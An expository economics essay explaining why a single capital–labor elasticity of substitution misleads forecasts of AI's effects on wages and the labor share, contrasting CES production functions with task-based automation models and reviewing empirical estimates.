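# Task-based models of automation and the limits of a single capital–labor elasticity for forecasting AI's effects

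## What the elasticity of substitution measures and where task models began

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, usually written σ, measures how readily an economy swaps machines for workers when one becomes more expensive relative to the other. The idea dates from the 1930s, and it matters in current debates about artificial intelligence because, in the simplest models, it determines whether better machines raise or lower workers' share of national income. Newer, task-based models divide production into individual tasks and track which ones people do and which ones machines do. Automation in these models means that machines take over a task people used to do. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same invention.

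### Output, wages and the labor share

An aggregate production function is a formula, Y = F(K, L), that gives an economy's total output, Y, from its capital, K (machines, buildings, software), and its labor, L (hours of work). Champernowne (1961), in *A Dynamic Growth Model Involving A Production Function*, called it "a convenient simplification", and thought it more convenient still if competition makes the wage equal to the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more hour of work. Under competition, a firm keeps hiring while an extra hour brings in more than it costs, and a firm that pays less than the hour is worth loses its workers to a rival. By the same reasoning, the rental price of capital equals capital's marginal product. The rental price is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year, whether the firm rents it or owns it.

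The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to workers, calculated as the wage times hours worked, divided by output. The rest is the capital share. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the labor share in the American private business sector averaged 65 percent between 1950 and 2023, leaving 35 percent for capital.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the capital–labor ratio that goes with a one percent change in the ratio of wages to the rental price of capital. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the rental price, and firms respond by using more capital per worker. If σ is 0.5, capital per worker rises by about 5 percent. Wages have risen by more than firms have cut their use of labor relative to capital, so income paid to labor rises by about 5 percent relative to income paid to capital. If σ is 1.5, capital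 per worker rises by about 15 percent and labor's relative income falls. The dividing line is a σ of exactly one, where the two changes cancel and the income shares stay the same.

Knoblach and Stöckl (2019), in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, trace the concept to John Hicks and Joan Robinson, who developed it separately. Hicks arrived at it in 1932 while studying how the supply of capital or labor affects the division of income. Robinson published the version above in 1933, measuring the response with output held constant. The two definitions agree when there are only two inputs, markets are perfectly competitive, and doubling both inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale).

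For the next few decades most theorists worked with the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which σ equals one and the shares never move. That suited the rough stability of income shares in many rich countries. It suited individual industries less well, and in 1961 Kenneth Arrow and his coauthors proposed a more flexible formula, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES production function:

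Y = γ [δK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−δ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is overall efficiency and δ sets how much capital counts relative to labor. The function gets its name from the elasticity being the same at every mix of inputs. As σ approaches zero, capital and labor must be used in fixed proportions. If each truck needs one driver, for example, a second truck without a driver adds nothing. As σ grows without limit, capital and labor become interchangeable at a constant rate. Economists call the two inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. An economy without workers produces nothing if the inputs are gross complements, but capital alone can still produce something if they are gross substitutes.

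### What better capital does to pay

Economists traditionally put a new technology into this formula by treating it as factor-augmenting, meaning that it acts like an increase in capital, or in labor, in every use. For capital, output becomes F(A × K, L), where A is the productivity of capital. A one percent rise in A has the same effect on output as one percent more machines of the old kind.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, set out what follows when the quantities of capital and labor are fixed. For each one percent improvement in capital:

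- the wage rises by (capital share)/σ percent;
- the labor share changes by (capital share) × (1/σ − 1) percent.

The first expression is always positive, so better capital never lowers the wage. The reason is constant returns to scale, under which anything that makes capital effectively more abundant makes an extra hour of work more productive. The second expression follows from the first. The labor share is the wage bill divided by output, so it changes by wage growth minus output growth, and output grows by the capital share, in percent. The labor share therefore falls only if σ is above one.

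Suppose a CES economy starts with the American average income shares, 35 percent for capital and 65 percent for labor, and effective capital doubles while the numbers of machines and workers stay fixed. The doubling multiplies the ratio of the capital share to the labor share by 2^((σ−1)/σ). With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio halves from 0.54 to 0.27 and the labor share rises to 79 percent. With σ = 1.5, the exponent is one third, so the ratio rises to 0.68 and the labor share falls to 60 percent.

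| σ | Output | Wage | Rental price of a machine | Labor share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +21% | +47% | −27% | 79% |
| 1 | +27% | +27% | +27% | 65% |
| 1.5 | +30% | +19% | +50% | 60% |

Workers gain in every row. They gain most where machines are poor substitutes for them, because effective capital is then abundant relative to the workers needed to use it. In that case, a machine earns its owner less than before, even though it does twice the work.

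So a forecaster who treats AI as better capital has to take a position on σ before saying who gains relative to whom. Most estimates of σ are below one, which on this reasoning means better machines would raise the labor share. Anyone who blames capital for the recent fall in that share has to assume σ is above one, and Knoblach and Stöckl point out that Thomas Piketty's account of the decline does so.

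The alternative is to treat the technology as better labor, as though every worker's hour had become longer. The wage then rises by 1 − (capital share)/σ percent for each one percent improvement, and the labor share falls if σ is below one. With a capital share of 0.35 and σ of 0.5, the wage gain is 0.3 percent. The wage would fall only if σ were lower than the capital share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo regard as unrealistic.

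### What the formula leaves out

Economists have modeled automation both as better capital and as better labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo list Kotlikoff and Sachs, Graetz and Michaels, and Nordhaus among the examples of the first approach, and Bessen as an example of the second. They object that both approaches omit what distinguishes automation, the transfer of work from people to machines.

When a car plant installs welding robots, the robots take over the welding from the plant's welders. Modeling the robots as better capital, as in F(A × K, L), implies instead that the plant has in effect acquired more of the equipment it already owned, and that its welders keep welding and become more valuable. The function has no term for the shift of welding from workers to machines. The elasticity σ doesn't capture this shift either, because it governs how firms respond to the prices of capital and labor,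 whereas the welders lost their work because machines became able to do more tasks.

It is also hard to decide whether a given invention augments capital or labor. Jones and Tonetti ask whether a better computer is like having twice as many old computers or like giving its user more time. The production function provides no way to choose, and the choice reverses the predicted effect on the labor share, as the table and the rule for better labor together imply. The answer is clearer in a task model, where a better computer raises the productivity of capital in the tasks that computers already do.

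Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, accept that the CES formula might mimic automation if the weight δ on capital were raised whenever machines took over some work. They object that nobody would know in advance which weights to change or by how much. That seems right, and it is a more serious problem for forecasting than for studying the past, where the observed shares can guide the adjustment.

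### Zeira's machines

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1998) had already built a model around the transfer of work from workers to machines. In the model, new technologies reduce the labor needed for production and increase the capital needed. The economy makes its final good from many intermediate goods, which later writers called tasks. Workers produce each intermediate good until someone invents a machine that can produce it. After that, firms may use either workers or the machine.

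Whether they use the machine depends on what workers cost. Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, later wrote the test out for a version in which manual work also needs some tools. Let the machine tie up m units of capital, while the manual method needs k units of capital and l units of labor. With a wage w and a rental price R, firms mechanize if

R × m ≤ R × k + w × l.

In a hypothetical example, the machine needs 10 units of capital, while the manual method needs 2 units of capital and 4 of labor. Mechanizing therefore uses 8 more units of capital and 4 fewer units of labor, so it is worthwhile only where the wage is at least twice the rental price of capital. Below that wage, firms won't use the machine even if its blueprint is freely available.

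This explains the 1998 paper's two main results. Only countries with high productivity adopt the labor-saving technologies, because only their wages are high enough to make adoption worthwhile. Adoption then widens the productivity gap between countries considerably. An earlier version, *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1995), stressed that small differences in underlying conditions can produce large and lasting differences in output.

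Mechanization also leads to further mechanization. It removes the demand for labor in one task but raises it in the remaining tasks, because workers there have more capital to work with. Wages then rise, which makes the next machine cost-effective. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, describe this as the second main finding of the 1998 model.

The effect of automation on income shares is easiest to see in the simple model in Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Tasks are combined using a Cobb–Douglas function, so each takes a fixed fraction of total spending. If machines perform tasks that account for 35 percent of spending, capital's share of income is 35 percent. If they take over tasks that account for another 10 percent of spending, the labor share falls from 65 to 55 percent. Yet for any given set of automated tasks, σ is exactly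 one, and under the factor-augmenting rule, no improvement in capital can change the labor share when σ = 1.

Zeira's 1998 model implies that growth rates and capital shares should rise together as automation spreads, but Aghion and colleagues note that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that the model sends the labor share to zero in the long run and leaves no room for the Solow residual, the part of output growth that increases in capital and labor do not account for. Their solution, like Acemoglu and Restrepo's, is to let the economy keep adding new tasks for people.

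Nakamura and Zeira credit Champernowne with the earliest task-based model, in a 1961 chapter that came before Zeira's work. They also describe the chapter as founding the aggregate production function on individual choices of technique, although economists now often set tasks and production functions against each other. Zeira added a setting in which wages, adoption and growth all determine one another.

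### Two elasticities, often one symbol

Task-based models add a second elasticity. The task elasticity, λ, measures how easily the output of one task replaces that of another. It is low in a restaurant, where extra deliveries do not make up for meals that nobody cooked. The elasticity σ measures substitution between capital and labor across the whole economy. The two differ because firms can change whether workers or machines do a task, as well as how much of it they buy.

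Suppose wages rise. Tasks that people perform become more expensive, and buyers shift somewhat toward the output of tasks that machines perform. The size of that shift depends on λ. Separately, some tasks sit on the border, where a person and a machine cost about the same, and the higher wage tips these over to machines. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the aggregate elasticity is the sum of the two responses:

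σ = λ + substitution from reassigning borderline tasks.

If no task is on the border, the second term is zero and σ equals λ. Otherwise σ is larger, sometimes substantially. They give an example, based on work by Hubmer and Restrepo, in which λ is below one and reassigning tasks raises σ to exactly one. Hicks had suspected something similar. According to Knoblach and Stöckl, he thought aggregate substitution came partly from firms switching between known methods, partly from new inventions, and partly from consumers switching between products.

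The symbol σ denotes different elasticities in different papers, so readers need to check how each paper defines it. Acemoglu and colleagues use λ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks and σ for the aggregate elasticity. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) used σ for tasks and ε_KL for capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti also use σ for tasks, as does *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) in the general version of its model.

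Jones and Tonetti set their σ at 0.3 and state that the elasticity between capital and labor is higher once firms can change which tasks they automate. Repeating the doubling exercise with 0.3 mistaken for the aggregate elasticity would show the labor share rising to 90 percent, compared with 79 percent at an aggregate elasticity of 0.5. The higher figure is correct only if capital becomes twice as productive and no tasks shift from workers to machines.

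## What theory shows about automation, wages and a changing elasticity

In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) built a task model that includes Zeira's as a special case. They let the task elasticity λ take any value and let the economy create new tasks for people. They derived the aggregate production function from the model rather than assuming it, so one can see where automation enters it and when σ differs from λ.

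### From a line of tasks to a production function

Picture the economy's tasks along a line of length one, running from N − 1 to N, with newer and more complex tasks further along. The economy combines their outputs with elasticity λ. Below a threshold I, machines are able to do the work. Above it, only people can. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo write the output of task i as

- y(i) = η(i)k(i) + γ(i)l(i) for tasks up to I;
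- y(i) = γ(i)l(i) for tasks above I.

Here k(i) and l(i) are the capital and labor used in the task, and η(i) and γ(i) are their productivities in it. Because the two terms are added, machines and people are perfect substitutes within an automatable task, so a firm uses whichever costs less per unit of output. That cost is R/η(i) for a machine and w/γ(i) for a worker. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this assumption with the example of a welding robot, which for practical purposes fully replaces a person at welding car parts. He acknowledges that the assumption fits less well where customers prefer dealing with a human.

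The model also assumes that γ(i)/η(i) rises along the line, which gives people a comparative advantage in the higher tasks. Machines therefore do the tasks at the bottom of the line, and people do those at the top.

The aggregate formula is easiest to derive when N = 1 and every productivity equals one. Firms spread the capital stock evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/I, and each of the remaining tasks gets L/(1−I) of labor. Combining the outputs gives

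Y = [I^(1/λ) K^((λ−1)/λ) + (1−I)^(1/λ) L^((λ−1)/λ)]^(λ/(λ−1))

This is a CES function with elasticity λ, but its weights depend on I. If productivities differ between tasks, integrals of those productivities replace I and 1−I. A forecaster who knows which tasks machines will take over can therefore use the model to calculate how much automation changes each weight.

### Why the labor share falls at any elasticity

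In the same simple case, dividing capital's income by labor's gives

capital share / labor share = (I/(1−I))^(1/λ) × (K/L)^((λ−1)/λ)

Automation raises I, which increases the first factor whatever the value of λ. Adding capital, or improving it in tasks that machines already do, changes the second factor in a direction that depends on whether λ is above or below one. The table illustrates this for an economy with K/L = 2 and I = 0.35.

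| λ | Labor share at the start | After I rises to 0.40 | After existing machines double in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 82% | 93% |
| 1 | 65% | 60% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 51% | 49% |

A forecaster who knows only that λ is 0.5 cannot predict whether the labor share will rise or fall. That depends on whether new machines perform already automated tasks better or take over tasks from people.

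The result holds only if the new machines are worth using. Where labor is too cheap for that, as in the poorer countries in Zeira's model, a further rise in I has no effect.

Restrepo adds that the prediction is most certain for the firms and industries that automate, because their loss of labor tasks outweighs any change in task prices at every λ. It is harder to tell whether automation raises or lowers the whole economy's labor share, because automation also raises wages and shifts business between firms and industries that differ in how much labor they use. He thinks these indirect effects are probably small.

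### Productivity against displacement

The wage is the labor share times output per worker, and automation pushes the two in opposite directions. For a small rise in I, Acemoglu and Restrepo split the percentage change in the wage into two parts:

- the productivity effect, which is 1/λ times the percentage rise in output;
- the displacement effect, which is −1/λ times γ(I)^(λ−1)/∫γ(i)^(λ−1)di for each unit rise in I, with the integral over labor's tasks.

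When a machine does a task more cheaply than workers did, output rises, and this raises demand for labor in the remaining tasks. But displacement lowers the wage, because the same number of workers must share fewer tasks, where an extra hour of work is worth less.

The Cobb–Douglas case, with λ = 1 and all productivities equal to one, makes the arithmetic simple:

Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1−I))^(1−I)

If the share of tasks that are automated, I, rises from 0.35 to 0.40, the labor share falls from 65 to 60 percent, even though the elasticity of substitution, σ, stays at one. The wage rises only if output grows by more than 8.3 percent, the growth needed to offset labor's smaller share.

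With K/L = 1, output grows by 2.6 percent and the wage falls by 5.3 percent. With K/L = 10, output grows by 15 percent and the wage rises by 6 percent. Before the change, a machine can do the borderline task for 54 percent of what a worker costs in the first economy, but for about 5 percent in the second, because capital is so plentiful there.

Automation therefore harms workers most when it is just good enough for firms to adopt and saves them little, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. The savings may be small because the machine is mediocre or because workers were already good at the task. The label can mislead, because wages can fall even when the savings are large. In the example with K/L = 1, the machine cuts the cost of the borderline task nearly in half and the wage still falls. The wage holds steady only when K/L reaches about 3, where the machine initially costs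 less than a fifth as much as the worker.

These numbers come from an illustration with a fixed capital stock, so they can't be used to estimate the size of real effects. But automation can lower the wage even without unusual parameter values. Acemoglu and Restrepo give an example with an elasticity of 0.7 in which this happens at a capital–output ratio of 3, roughly the American figure.

### New tasks and better tools

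A rise in N adds a new task at the top of the line and drops the oldest task from the bottom. Labor's part of the line grows, and the wage and the labor share rise, again at any λ. The rental price of capital may fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of the Second Industrial Revolution, when railroads replaced the stagecoach but also created work for engineers, conductors and back-office staff. If I and N advance at the same pace, the labor share stays constant.

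The last column of the table above shows the deepening of automation, when machines get better at work they already do. This always raises the wage, in line with the factor-augmenting rule. Machines that improve at everything also compete more strongly with workers for tasks at the border between human and machine work. Acemoglu and colleagues show that workers who are easily replaced in those tasks gain less from such improvement, or may lose.

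They also distinguish new tasks from better tools for existing tasks. A better hammer makes carpenters more productive at hammering. If λ is below one, the price of hammering falls by more than its quantity rises, so most of the benefit goes to other workers and the carpenters' wages can drop. New tasks avoid this problem because they spread the same hours over more kinds of work. A technology that "augments" workers therefore won't necessarily raise their wages.

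### An elasticity that depends on what limits automation

So far I has stayed fixed unless someone invented something, and σ has equaled λ. *The Race Between Machine and Man* also covers the case in which firms have more automation technology than they want to use. Let capital be equally productive in every task, as it is in that paper, and leave out its intermediate inputs. Supply and demand for the two factors then require

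ln(K/L) = λ ln(w/R) − ln ∫γ(i)^(λ−1)di + ln(I − N + 1)

where I now stands for the border that firms actually choose. A small move in the border changes the last two terms by D per unit, where

D = γ(I)^(λ−1)/∫γ(i)^(λ−1)di + 1/(I − N + 1)

If invention limits automation, the border cannot respond to prices. The last two terms don't move, and σ = λ. If firms choose freely, they set the border where a person and a machine cost the same, which means w/R = γ(I). Write ε for the steepness of comparative advantage at the border, the proportional rise in γ per unit of the line. A one percent rise in w/R then moves the border by 0.01/ε, and

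σ = λ + D/ε.

Acemoglu and Restrepo derive this as their "technology-free" elasticity. It always exceeds λ, so Jones and Tonetti can treat a measured σ as an upper bound on λ. It is large when the schedule is shallow, because many tasks are then close to the border.

As an illustration, let γ(i) = exp(εi), with N = 1, λ = 0.5 and I = 0.35:

| What limits automation | Steepness ε | σ |
|---|---|---|
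| Invention | any | 0.5 |
| Firms' choice | 4 | about 1.9 |
| Firms' choice | 20 | about 1.1 |

Both values can occur in one economy. With ε = 4 and machines able to do tasks up to 0.35, σ changes when the wage is about 4.1 times the rental price. Above that ratio, firms would like to automate more but lack the technology, and σ is 0.5. Below it, they start giving tasks back to workers, and σ jumps to about 1.9. An economist who measured 0.5 above the ratio would greatly underestimate how much firms would shift toward labor if wages fell well below it.

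With this exponential schedule and λ below one, the free elasticity stays above one however large ε becomes. But if machines did well up to a certain task and then abruptly became much worse, few tasks would be near the border, and σ would stay close to λ. Restrepo therefore expects that σ could well be below one even when firms can reassign tasks. Theory alone cannot determine σ, because it depends on how machines and people compare in the tasks around the border.

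Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that estimates of the elasticity recover λ when firms cannot reassign tasks, and a larger value when they can.

An earlier draft of the same model, *The Race between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2015), also includes a long-run elasticity. The draft lets the capital stock grow and lets inventors choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones. A burst of automation lowers the wage relative to the rental price of capital. This makes labor-using inventions more profitable, so inventors turn to new tasks and the labor share returns to its old level. Because the shock does not permanently change the shares, the long-run elasticity is one. It need not be larger than the elasticity with free choice of tasks, as the table shows.

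After a burst of automation, the labor share recovers only if the burst came from a lucky run of automation inventions. If automation becomes permanently easier to invent relative to new tasks, the economy settles at a lower labor share and lower employment. In the 2016 version, a low enough long-run rental price of capital leads to the automation of every task. So anyone who applies the long-run elasticity of one to AI assumes that AI does not change how easy automation is to invent.

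### When capital can grow

The falling wage in the Cobb–Douglas example depended on a fixed capital stock. Automation raises the rental price of capital, which encourages people to save and build more machines. If they do so until the rental price returns to its original level, capital per worker grows by 30 percent in the economy that began with K/L = 1. The wage then ends up 5.3 percent above its original level instead of 5.3 percent below. The labor share stays at 60 percent, which is lower than before automation, but workers as a group earn more.

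Under competition, the price of the final good equals its cost. A new machine lowers that cost at existing wages, and if the price of capital does not change, firms compete for workers until higher wages have used up the saving. In Acemoglu and colleagues' equation for this result, the average wage change, weighted by each group's share of income, equals the gain in total factor productivity, the output obtained from given inputs. The equation requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale and a fully elastic supply of capital. Restrepo traces the idea to Herbert Simon in 1965.

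In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) test verbal claims that new technology could harm workers on average, or even all of them. They find that average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, a condition they say the data support. They also think wages are unlikely to fall for every worker.

An average can rise while many people lose. Acemoglu and colleagues give three conditions under which a group's real wage falls:

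- automation concentrates on that group's tasks;
- the group cannot easily take over tasks from other workers;
- the cost savings are small.

Automation lowers a group's wages only if displacement is concentrated on that group, its workers cannot move freely into other groups' tasks, and the cost savings are small. If displacement were spread evenly, every group would share in the average gain. If workers could move freely into one another's tasks, competition would spread the loss until all wages rose together. Large enough savings would raise demand for all workers.

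So-so automation, which lowers costs only slightly, can redistribute a lot of income while adding little to it. If machines save 10 percent of the cost of the tasks they take over, workers' proportional loss of tasks is ten times the resulting productivity gain.

Automation may also lower wages outside the automated occupations. Displaced workers compete for tasks they can do nearly as well as the people already doing them, and those people may then compete for other workers' tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects and use them to explain how automating middle-skill work can lower wages at the bottom. Ripple effects spread the loss over more workers, which reduces it for those displaced first.

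### More capital can also mean more automation

The recovery of wages relied on extra capital benefiting workers. In *Capital and Wages*, Acemoglu (2024) confirms that it does when technology is fixed, then lets technology respond to the supply of capital. In his model, many firms hire workers and capital, while a separate monopolist develops their technology and chooses how much of production to automate. More capital makes automation more attractive to the monopolist, and the resulting displacement of workers may lower wages by more than the extra capital raised them.

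In his Cobb–Douglas example, output is proportional to (1−θ)K^θ L^(1−θ), where θ measures automation and is also the capital share. The developer chooses θ so that 1−θ = 1/ln(K/L). When K/L doubles from 3 to 6, θ rises from 0.09 to 0.44 and the wage falls by 25 percent. If θ had stayed at 0.09, the wage would have risen by 6 percent.

At any given θ, σ in this economy is exactly one. Yet w/R falls by about three quarters as capital per worker doubles, so an economist who calculated σ from the two observations would get a negative number.

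The example shows that the result is possible, under assumptions that favor it. The term 1−θ in front lowers output as automation increases, and Acemoglu says he chose that form to focus on the more interesting case. Once K/L passes about 7.4, more capital raises the wage again. The result also requires that the people who choose the technology be different from those who hire. If each firm chose its own technology, with no effect on other firms, profit maximization would rule out the result.

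That last condition largely reconciles the paper with Caselli and Manning. A monopolist developer breaks their assumption of competitive markets, and the static example fixes the quantity of capital rather than its price. Separating inventing from hiring seems realistic for AI, which a few developers sell to many employers. Acemoglu leaves open the empirical question of whether the automation response is strong enough.

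He also shows that the mechanism is compatible with a century of rising wages. When he adds steady improvements in labor's productivity, wages grow in the long run. But a permanent rise in the saving rate induces more automation, puts wages below the path they would otherwise have followed, and slows their growth from then on.

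## What the data show about the elasticity and about displaced tasks

Economists have published thousands of estimates of σ. Most of the more careful estimates are below one, but they don't all measure the same thing, because firms could reassign tasks between workers and machines in some settings and hardly at all in others. Automation and a change in prices can also produce the same changes in the usual data. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure the displaced tasks directly.

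### Estimates of σ

Most studies start from the mix of inputs that a cost-minimizing firm with a CES production function would choose. For small percentage changes, that mix satisfies

change in K/L = σ × (change in w/R) + (σ − 1) × (change in A_K/A_L)

where A_K and A_L are the productivities of capital and labor in the factor-augmenting sense. Researchers have data on K/L and w/R. They have none on the last term, so they assume that it is zero, or that it follows a steady trend.

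Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. The simple average is 0.9, close to the Cobb–Douglas value of one, but they argue that this is much too high. Imprecise estimates should be as likely to be too low as too high, but these tend to be large, which suggests that researchers and journals set aside low or insignificant results. Correcting for that bias lowers the average to 0.5.

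Differences in method account for the rest of the drop. Studies report higher values when they compare countries rather than industries, and when they use only firms' demand for labor rather than their demand for both labor and capital. For studies that compare industries and use both demands, the implied mean is 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval extending up to 0.6. Gechert and colleagues concede that "best practice" is partly subjective, but someone would have to reject at least one of their two preferences, for comparing industries and for using both demands, to return to an estimate near 0.9.

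*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) did a similar exercise for the United States alone, with 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. It found that the estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about technical change, the last term in the equation. Gechert and colleagues found that those assumptions had little systematic effect in their worldwide sample. Even if they are right, the studies could share an error, because a smooth trend in A_K/A_L poorly approximates machines taking over tasks in bursts.

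One way around the problem is to compare plants at a single date, which requires no assumption about how technology evolves. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) does this for American manufacturing and then adds up the plants' responses. The resulting aggregate elasticity is 0.5 to 0.7 and has declined slightly since 1970. The plant data come from the Census of Manufactures between 1987 and 2007, according to the paper's supplement.

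Adding up across plants matters because an economy can substitute capital for labor even if no plant does. When wages rise, costs rise less at plants that use little labor, so those plants take customers from the others. In an early version of the paper, Raval and Oberfield write the aggregate elasticity as a weighted average of the elasticity of substitution within plants and the elasticity of demand for plants' products. Suppose the first is 0.4, the second is 3, and demand has a weight of 10 percent. The aggregate elasticity is then 0.66. The weight on demand grows as plants differ more in capital intensity, and would be zero if they all had the same capital intensity.

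Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 paper by Young that estimates the elasticity between capital and labor to be below one, at 0.4 to 0.5. Young uses American industry data over time and a production function with capital, labor and intermediate inputs.

The best-known estimate of σ above one comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who compared countries in which investment goods became cheaper at different speeds. Labor shares fell more where these prices fell more, as expected if capital and labor were gross substitutes. The comparison works if other changes in technology were unrelated to the fall in prices. If the countries where equipment prices fell fastest also automated fastest, the estimate of σ would include the effect of automation. Gechert and colleagues report that Glover and Short have traced the high estimate to biases, and cross-country comparisons generally tend to give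 high values.

### One fall in the labor share, two explanations

Suppose capital per worker rises by 10 percent while wages rise by 5 percent relative to the rental price of capital. The labor share falls from 65 percent to about 64 percent. An economist who assumes that technology favored neither input will conclude that σ is about 2. On this reading, capital became relatively cheap, and firms bought so much more of it that its share of income rose.

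In the simple task model, with λ = 0.5 and a border that only invention can move, the higher relative wage explains a rise in capital per worker of about 2.5 percent. The rest follows if machines took over a few more tasks, raising I from 0.35 to about 0.37. Both accounts fit the numbers exactly, but they differ on what still cheaper capital would do. It would lower the labor share again in the first account and raise it in the second, unless it came with more automation.

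In 1978, Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that data on output, inputs and prices over time cannot separately identify the elasticity of substitution (σ) and the bias of technical change if technical change can take any form. More years of data don't help, because each year adds another unknown change in technology. To estimate σ, economists have to restrict technical change, for example by assuming steady productivity trends, and the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

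The plant comparisons count against the cheap-capital account. In a 2014 version of their paper, with σ at about 0.7, Oberfield and Raval concluded that mechanisms working only through the prices of capital and labor could not explain the decline in manufacturing's labor share. Either technology or what firms charge must have changed.

Data on particular machines suggest that automation lowers labor's share of an industry's value added. In a review of this work, Restrepo reports that when an American industry went from no robots to 10 per thousand workers, the level in metalworking, its value added rose by 12.5 percent, its employment fell by 6.25 percent and its labor share fell by 5 percentage points. For computer-controlled machine tools, a 10-point rise in the imported share of an industry's machine tools went with a 1.6-point fall in its labor share. Robots, specialized software and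 dedicated machinery together account for about half of the differences between industries in how far the labor share fell from 1987 to 2016.

On its own, this evidence is consistent with σ above one, since a robot is also a piece of cheap capital. It refutes that view only in combination with the estimates of σ below one, which imply that cheaper machines in unchanged tasks should have raised the labor share in those industries.

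### Markups and large firms

A third explanation involves neither elasticity. If a firm spends 65 cents of every dollar of cost on labor and sells at cost, its labor share is 65 percent. If it charges 20 percent above cost, its labor share is 54 percent, though it makes its product the same way. The markup, which is the gap between price and cost, is profit rather than payment for machines. The labor share of the whole economy can therefore fall just because customers move to firms with high markups.

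The strongest evidence for this view comes from data on individual firms. In *Not a Typical Firm*, Hubmer and Restrepo (2023) note that the labor share in American manufacturing fell by 20 percentage points between the 1980s and 2012, while the median manufacturing firm's labor share rose from 71 to 74 percent. If all firms used the same technology, cheaper capital should have lowered the labor share in all of them. A shift of sales toward large firms with high markups fits the pattern better.

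They reply that firms don't all use the same technology, because automating a task has a fixed cost. A car maker that wants robots to weld must pay engineers to reorganize the plant, redesign some parts and write the software. This costs the same whether the firm makes a thousand cars or a million, so large firms automate more often than small ones. In a government survey of 300,000 firms, the largest 1 percent in each industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms somewhat above the middle in size, and about three times as likely to use robots. Hubmer and Restrepo estimate that, for the largest listed manufacturers, a 1 percent increase in capital raised output by 0.11 percent before 1980 and by 0.31 percent after 2000.

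In their model, a fall in the price of capital moves the labor share in opposite directions at different firms, so no single elasticity describes both responses. The median firm keeps its workers in the same tasks, where capital and labor are complements, and its labor share rises. Large firms pay to automate more tasks, and their labor share falls enough to lower the aggregate share.

Hubmer and Restrepo fit the model to the years 1982 to 2012 and find that cheaper capital, especially for tasks that people had been doing, explains most of the fall in manufacturing's labor share. Reallocation toward high-markup firms matters more in retail, where, together with wider access to customers, it accounts for a fifth of the fall in the labor share and 90 percent of the rise in sales concentration. The exercise attributes everything to these two causes, so it can compare them but would miss a third.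 However, it agrees with their separate markup estimates, which show no rise in the aggregate manufacturing markup over the period.

### Workers who lost tasks

Acemoglu and colleagues look for displacement in workers' pay. They divide the American workforce into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether a person was born in the country, and follow each group's wages and hours from 1980 to 2016. Nobody recorded which tasks these groups lost, so they infer the losses in three steps:

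- They predict how far automation lowered each industry's labor share, using its robots, dedicated machinery and specialized software.
- They assign the lost tasks to workers in routine occupations, in proportion to each group's share of that work in 1980.
- They average over industries, according to where each group earned its pay.

By this measure, the average worker's group lost 19 percent of its tasks, and groups without a college degree lost 20 to 30 percent. New tasks, measured by counting new job titles in official lists of occupations, brought an average gain of 22 percent, which went disproportionately to educated workers.

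When a group lost 10 percent more of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell by 8.2 percent. Gains of 10 percent in new tasks were associated with 8.5 percent higher relative wages and 26 percent more hours. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute 67 to 84 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups to automation and new tasks. The upper figure also includes the contribution of controls for education, gender and industry. In estimates with those controls, the task measures alone account for 78 to 80 percent.

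It is less certain how much of the effect comes from automation and how much from new tasks, because the groups that lost the most tasks also gained the fewest new ones. The estimated effect of new tasks falls by nearly two thirds when the regression also includes automation. The results also depend heavily on the routine-work assumption, since any other force that hurt routine workers in the same industries could be mistaken for automation. In earlier research, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the automation results held after controlling for Chinese imports, offshoring, minimum wages and union coverage.

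These regressions compare groups with one another, so they cannot measure automation's effect on wages across the economy. If cheaper production had raised everyone's pay by another 10 percent, the estimated effects of displacement would be the same. They also leave out the ripple effects on workers who compete with the displaced.

To fill both gaps, Acemoglu and colleagues turn to the full task model. They set λ at 0.5, from Danish manufacturing, and choose the ease of reassigning tasks between capital and labor so that σ is 0.6, in line with Oberfield and Raval. They assume that automation saves 30 percent of the cost of each task, a figure taken from industrial robots. The model then gives these contributions for 1980 to 2016:

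| Source of change | Share of between-group wage changes explained | Effect on average wages |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 55% | +4.4% |
| New tasks | 9% | +7.1% |
| Productivity of individual sectors | 7% | +15.4% |
| Markups | 1% | −3.9% |

Automation lowered the wages of high school graduates by 4.3 percent and raised those of college graduates by 17.6 percent. Markups barely affected relative wages because they rose in industries with about the same mix of workers as other industries. We can infer little from this about their effect on the labor share.

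The estimates of average effects are less reliable than those of relative effects. The gain from automation depends directly on the assumed 30 percent saving, and a 15 percent saving would roughly halve it. In total, the model predicts wage growth of 23 percent, but actual growth was about 5 percent after adjusting for changes in the workforce.

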